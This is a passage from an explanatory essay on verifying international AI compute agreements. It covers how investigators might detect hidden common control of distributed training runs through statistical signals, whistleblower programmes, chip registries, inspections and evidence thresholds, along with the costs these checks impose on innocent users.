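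Suppose the test looks for regular exchanges of data, and the second signal is that both sites pause at the same times. Two unrelated companies that rent from one cloud provider may both send regular backups to the same service and both pause when the provider's network fails. The pauses might coincide in 4% of all unlinked pairs, but in 40% of the unlinked pairs that the test has already flagged. If they still coincide in 80% of linked pairs, the second signal is only twice as likely in a flagged pair that is linked as in one that isn't. The probability of common control then rises from 9% to 16%, rather than to the 66% that the 4% rate would give.

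Documents can have the same problem. Three databases that name the same beneficial owner count as one piece of evidence if they all copied one company filing.

Investigators can also find false links by searching hard for connections between two companies they already suspect. If they check for 20 kinds of coincidence, such as a shared lender or former employee, and each occurs independently in 5% of unrelated pairs, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one in any unrelated pair. They can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which signals will count and checking how often these appear in pairs known to be unrelated.

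### Innocent patterns and invisible control

Small AI projects tend to use free software, rented chips and grants, so independent projects can look like branches of one organisation:

| What they share | Why it looks like central control | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source code | Same settings, same training rhythm, updates on the same day | Whether each project can refuse an update, and whether any has done so |
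| A cloud provider | Similar internet addresses, identical chips, simultaneous failures | Who holds each account and can give orders to the provider |
| A grant funder | One source of money, the same reporting dates | Whether the grant lets the funder choose the code or data, or only stop paying |

Evidence of independence, such as a lawsuit between two suspected partners, should lower the odds, though a controller could stage a disagreement.

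The opposite error is to miss control that leaves no technical trace. The head of a parent company might phone five subsidiaries and tell them what to train. A lender might threaten to call in a loan, or a government might give a company secret orders. A buyer might have a private contract to receive the weights when training ends. In each case, the power readings, network traffic and code could look the same as those of independent partners. Investigators need documents or someone who knows about the arrangement to discover it.

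### Whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people who could report a hidden controller. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built or maintained the data centres. If each insider had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, a project with 300 insiders would have a 95% chance of at least one report, and a project with 20 would have an 18% chance.

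Rahman expects distributed evasion to be especially vulnerable, because somebody has to buy, install and maintain hardware at hundreds of sites. That is plausible, but a technician who installs one rack may not know that it is part of a larger run, and even an engineer who knows about the run may not know who directs it. There could be far fewer useful witnesses than workers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also warns that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs, and its three examples date from 2023 and 2024.

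The paper describes a way to protect employees whose government or employer might be watching them. Staff would regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors, and all visits would be the same length so that the employer could not tell who had reported something. Employees could also check the parts of their employer's official declarations that concern their work, which would help those who have seen a violation without knowing it. For example, an engineer who takes daily instructions from another company might read that the two companies are independent and realise that the declaration is false.

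On 20 May 2026 the US Senate sent the House its bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate passes Rounds’ bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips*. A House committee had approved a companion bill in April (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), but there were no reports of a full House vote by early December. The bill was also not among the three chip bills that The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) listed in November as part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

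The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would give the Commerce Department 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. People could report anonymously, but to qualify for a reward they would have to submit their information under penalty of perjury, and the department could require their name before paying. The department could refuse further reports from anyone who had repeatedly submitted reports that were not credible. An employee dismissed for reporting could sue to get the job back and receive double the lost pay.

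The bill covers only export violations, so it would reward a warehouse worker who revealed a diverted shipment, but not an engineer who revealed that five supposedly independent developers were under the same control. Rahman proposes a parallel programme for reporting unauthorised training runs.

### Money and surprise visits

Financial investigators can look for a common payer, unexplained loans or purchases that a company's declared business does not justify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests simple plausibility checks. For example, an AI company that claimed to use $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations would deserve a closer look. People can forge accounts, but doing so is riskier if a colleague in the finance department might report them.

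These methods work better for large runs. Rahman estimates that a run on the scale of Llama 3.1 would need about $441 million of hardware if the developer kept every site below the reporting limits, and argues that private purchases of that size are easy to detect in a market economy. But the $1.6 million needed to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be an ordinary purchase for many companies.

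Records of chip ownership also have gaps. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. They could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million untraced. If those were all as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours. Nobody is likely to have them all, but the records alone are not enough to rule out a large hidden run. The paper recommends whistleblower programmes partly for this reason.

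Inspections at short notice, often called challenge inspections, could provide evidence to support a suspicion. Rahman cites American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities as a precedent. Inspecting one node may reveal the addresses of others, copies of the code and the account that sends instructions. But some distributed runs can continue when a node disappears, so Rahman recommends coordinating inspections of all the suspected sites. Otherwise the operators of the remaining sites would have time to move the work or delete their records.

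To find out who is in control, inspectors could ask staff separately whom they call when training fails and who last approved a change to the data. If their answers name the same outside company, that would be strong evidence that the company is in control. But inspectors need to know which sites to visit, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that finding them becomes harder as training spreads over many small sites.

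### Six layers of verification

The same paper proposes six ways for rival governments to check each other's large AI projects, and describes them as largely independent. Its comparison of their strengths draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, so it reflects informed judgement rather than trials.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Severe security problems; some existing chips might need replacing |
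| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total computation, and inspectors repeat some of the declared work | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
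| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

In principle, any fully working layer could verify compliance on its own. According to the paper, the three technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until researchers solve several problems, but the other three could provide some assurance with little preparation.

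The six layers are less independent when used to determine who controls a run. Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same employees, so a small, loyal group could defeat both. The technical layers mainly show what the chips did, not who gave the orders.

The technical layers also focus on specialised AI chips, so a run on thousands of consumer devices could escape them. According to the paper, the human layers should still be useful in that case because so many people would have to take part. This argument is weaker for a volunteer network, where most contributors may believe that nobody is in charge.

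### How well countermeasures might work

Rahman rated six measures against distributed evasion, separately for private groups and for states:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
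| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration above 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are also judgements rather than measurements. They describe how well each measure would work if governments managed to implement it, which is why speed limits get a "high" against private groups even though Rahman considers them unworkable. They also cover finding hidden runs, not identifying who controls them.

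Researchers disagree most about whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, even against well-resourced governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the effectiveness of both unclear, and Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to do little against states, because a foreign programme cannot easily reach or protect people inside a secret government project. Rahman's reasoning seems right for a training run in one closed country, but a state that used front companies abroad would have to involve more outsiders, some of whom would be easier to reach.

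### The cost to honest users

False links burden the sites they wrongly connect. If both sites in each false link had to spend five hours answering questions, the 4,990 false links in the thousand-site example would take up about 50,000 hours. A large company has lawyers for this, but three university groups sharing a grant probably do not. The university groups are also more likely to be flagged, because they share more services.

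Checking for links also requires private information. Traffic records can reveal a company's business partners, and chip readings may reveal parts of its model's design. Tracing a volunteer's payments could expose transactions unrelated to training. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, warn that governments could use hardware monitoring to spy on people with legitimate uses for their chips.

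*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that badly designed checks could hold back innovation and concentrate power in inspectors' hands. It suggests agreeing in advance on what inspectors may ask employees, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that works through the monitoring equipment. It also declines to recommend better lie detectors, which would make interviews more reliable but be easy to abuse.

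The paper's simplest safeguard is to monitor only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which would spare most universities and small companies. Distributed training makes that harder, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres if a government is trying to evade an agreement. A compromise would be to collect only basic ownership and location records for small sites, and to ask for more when several independent signals connect a site to a large run.

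### How much proof is enough

The evidence needed should depend on the consequences of a mistake. If acting against an innocent party does harm A, and failing to act against a guilty one does harm B, acting makes sense when the probability of guilt exceeds

$$p^{*}=\frac{A}{A+B}$$

The harms in this table are only illustrative, and a government would have to choose its own:

| Decision | Harm if the party is innocent (A) | Harm of not acting if guilty (B) | Probability needed |
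|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Require registration | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Impose a penalty | 19 | 1 | 95% |

With these values, the flagged pair's 9% would justify an inquiry. The inquiry should start with a request for an explanation, because most of the companies asked will be innocent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also recommends this first step. If doubts remain, inspectors could concentrate their ordinary checks on the suspicious sites, and only then ask for more intrusive access.

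The 66% after a second signal would be enough to require registration if the signals were independent, but 16% would not be. A rule could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring every participant in a large shared run to register, whoever controls it. Officials would then have to prove only that the sites trained one model, and a group of independent universities would not have to accept a finding that one of them was secretly in charge.

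Neither figure is close to sufficient for a penalty. Another independent signal that is about ten times more likely under common control would raise the probability to 95%, but a court should still want evidence about the particular people it is punishing, such as written orders, control of a signing key or testimony that the defence can challenge. It may also have to establish that they knew about the violation, which a calculation based on how often other companies' sites are linked cannot show.

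An emergency may justify acting sooner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists temporarily shutting down suspected clusters as an option, but acknowledges that this could be very expensive. It also suggests partial penalties when the evidence is ambiguous, to deter a country from committing many small violations that are each hard to prove. Such penalties might be acceptable between governments that had agreed to them in a treaty, but imposing them on companies or universities would mean knowingly punishing some that had done nothing wrong.

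Refusing to cooperate can count as evidence, and a treaty could make refusal itself a violation. But a hospital may have good reasons not to open its patient records, so inspectors should first offer it another way to show who controls its compute. For instance, it could let them speak to its engineers or show them the minutes of a meeting at which it overruled its supposed controller.
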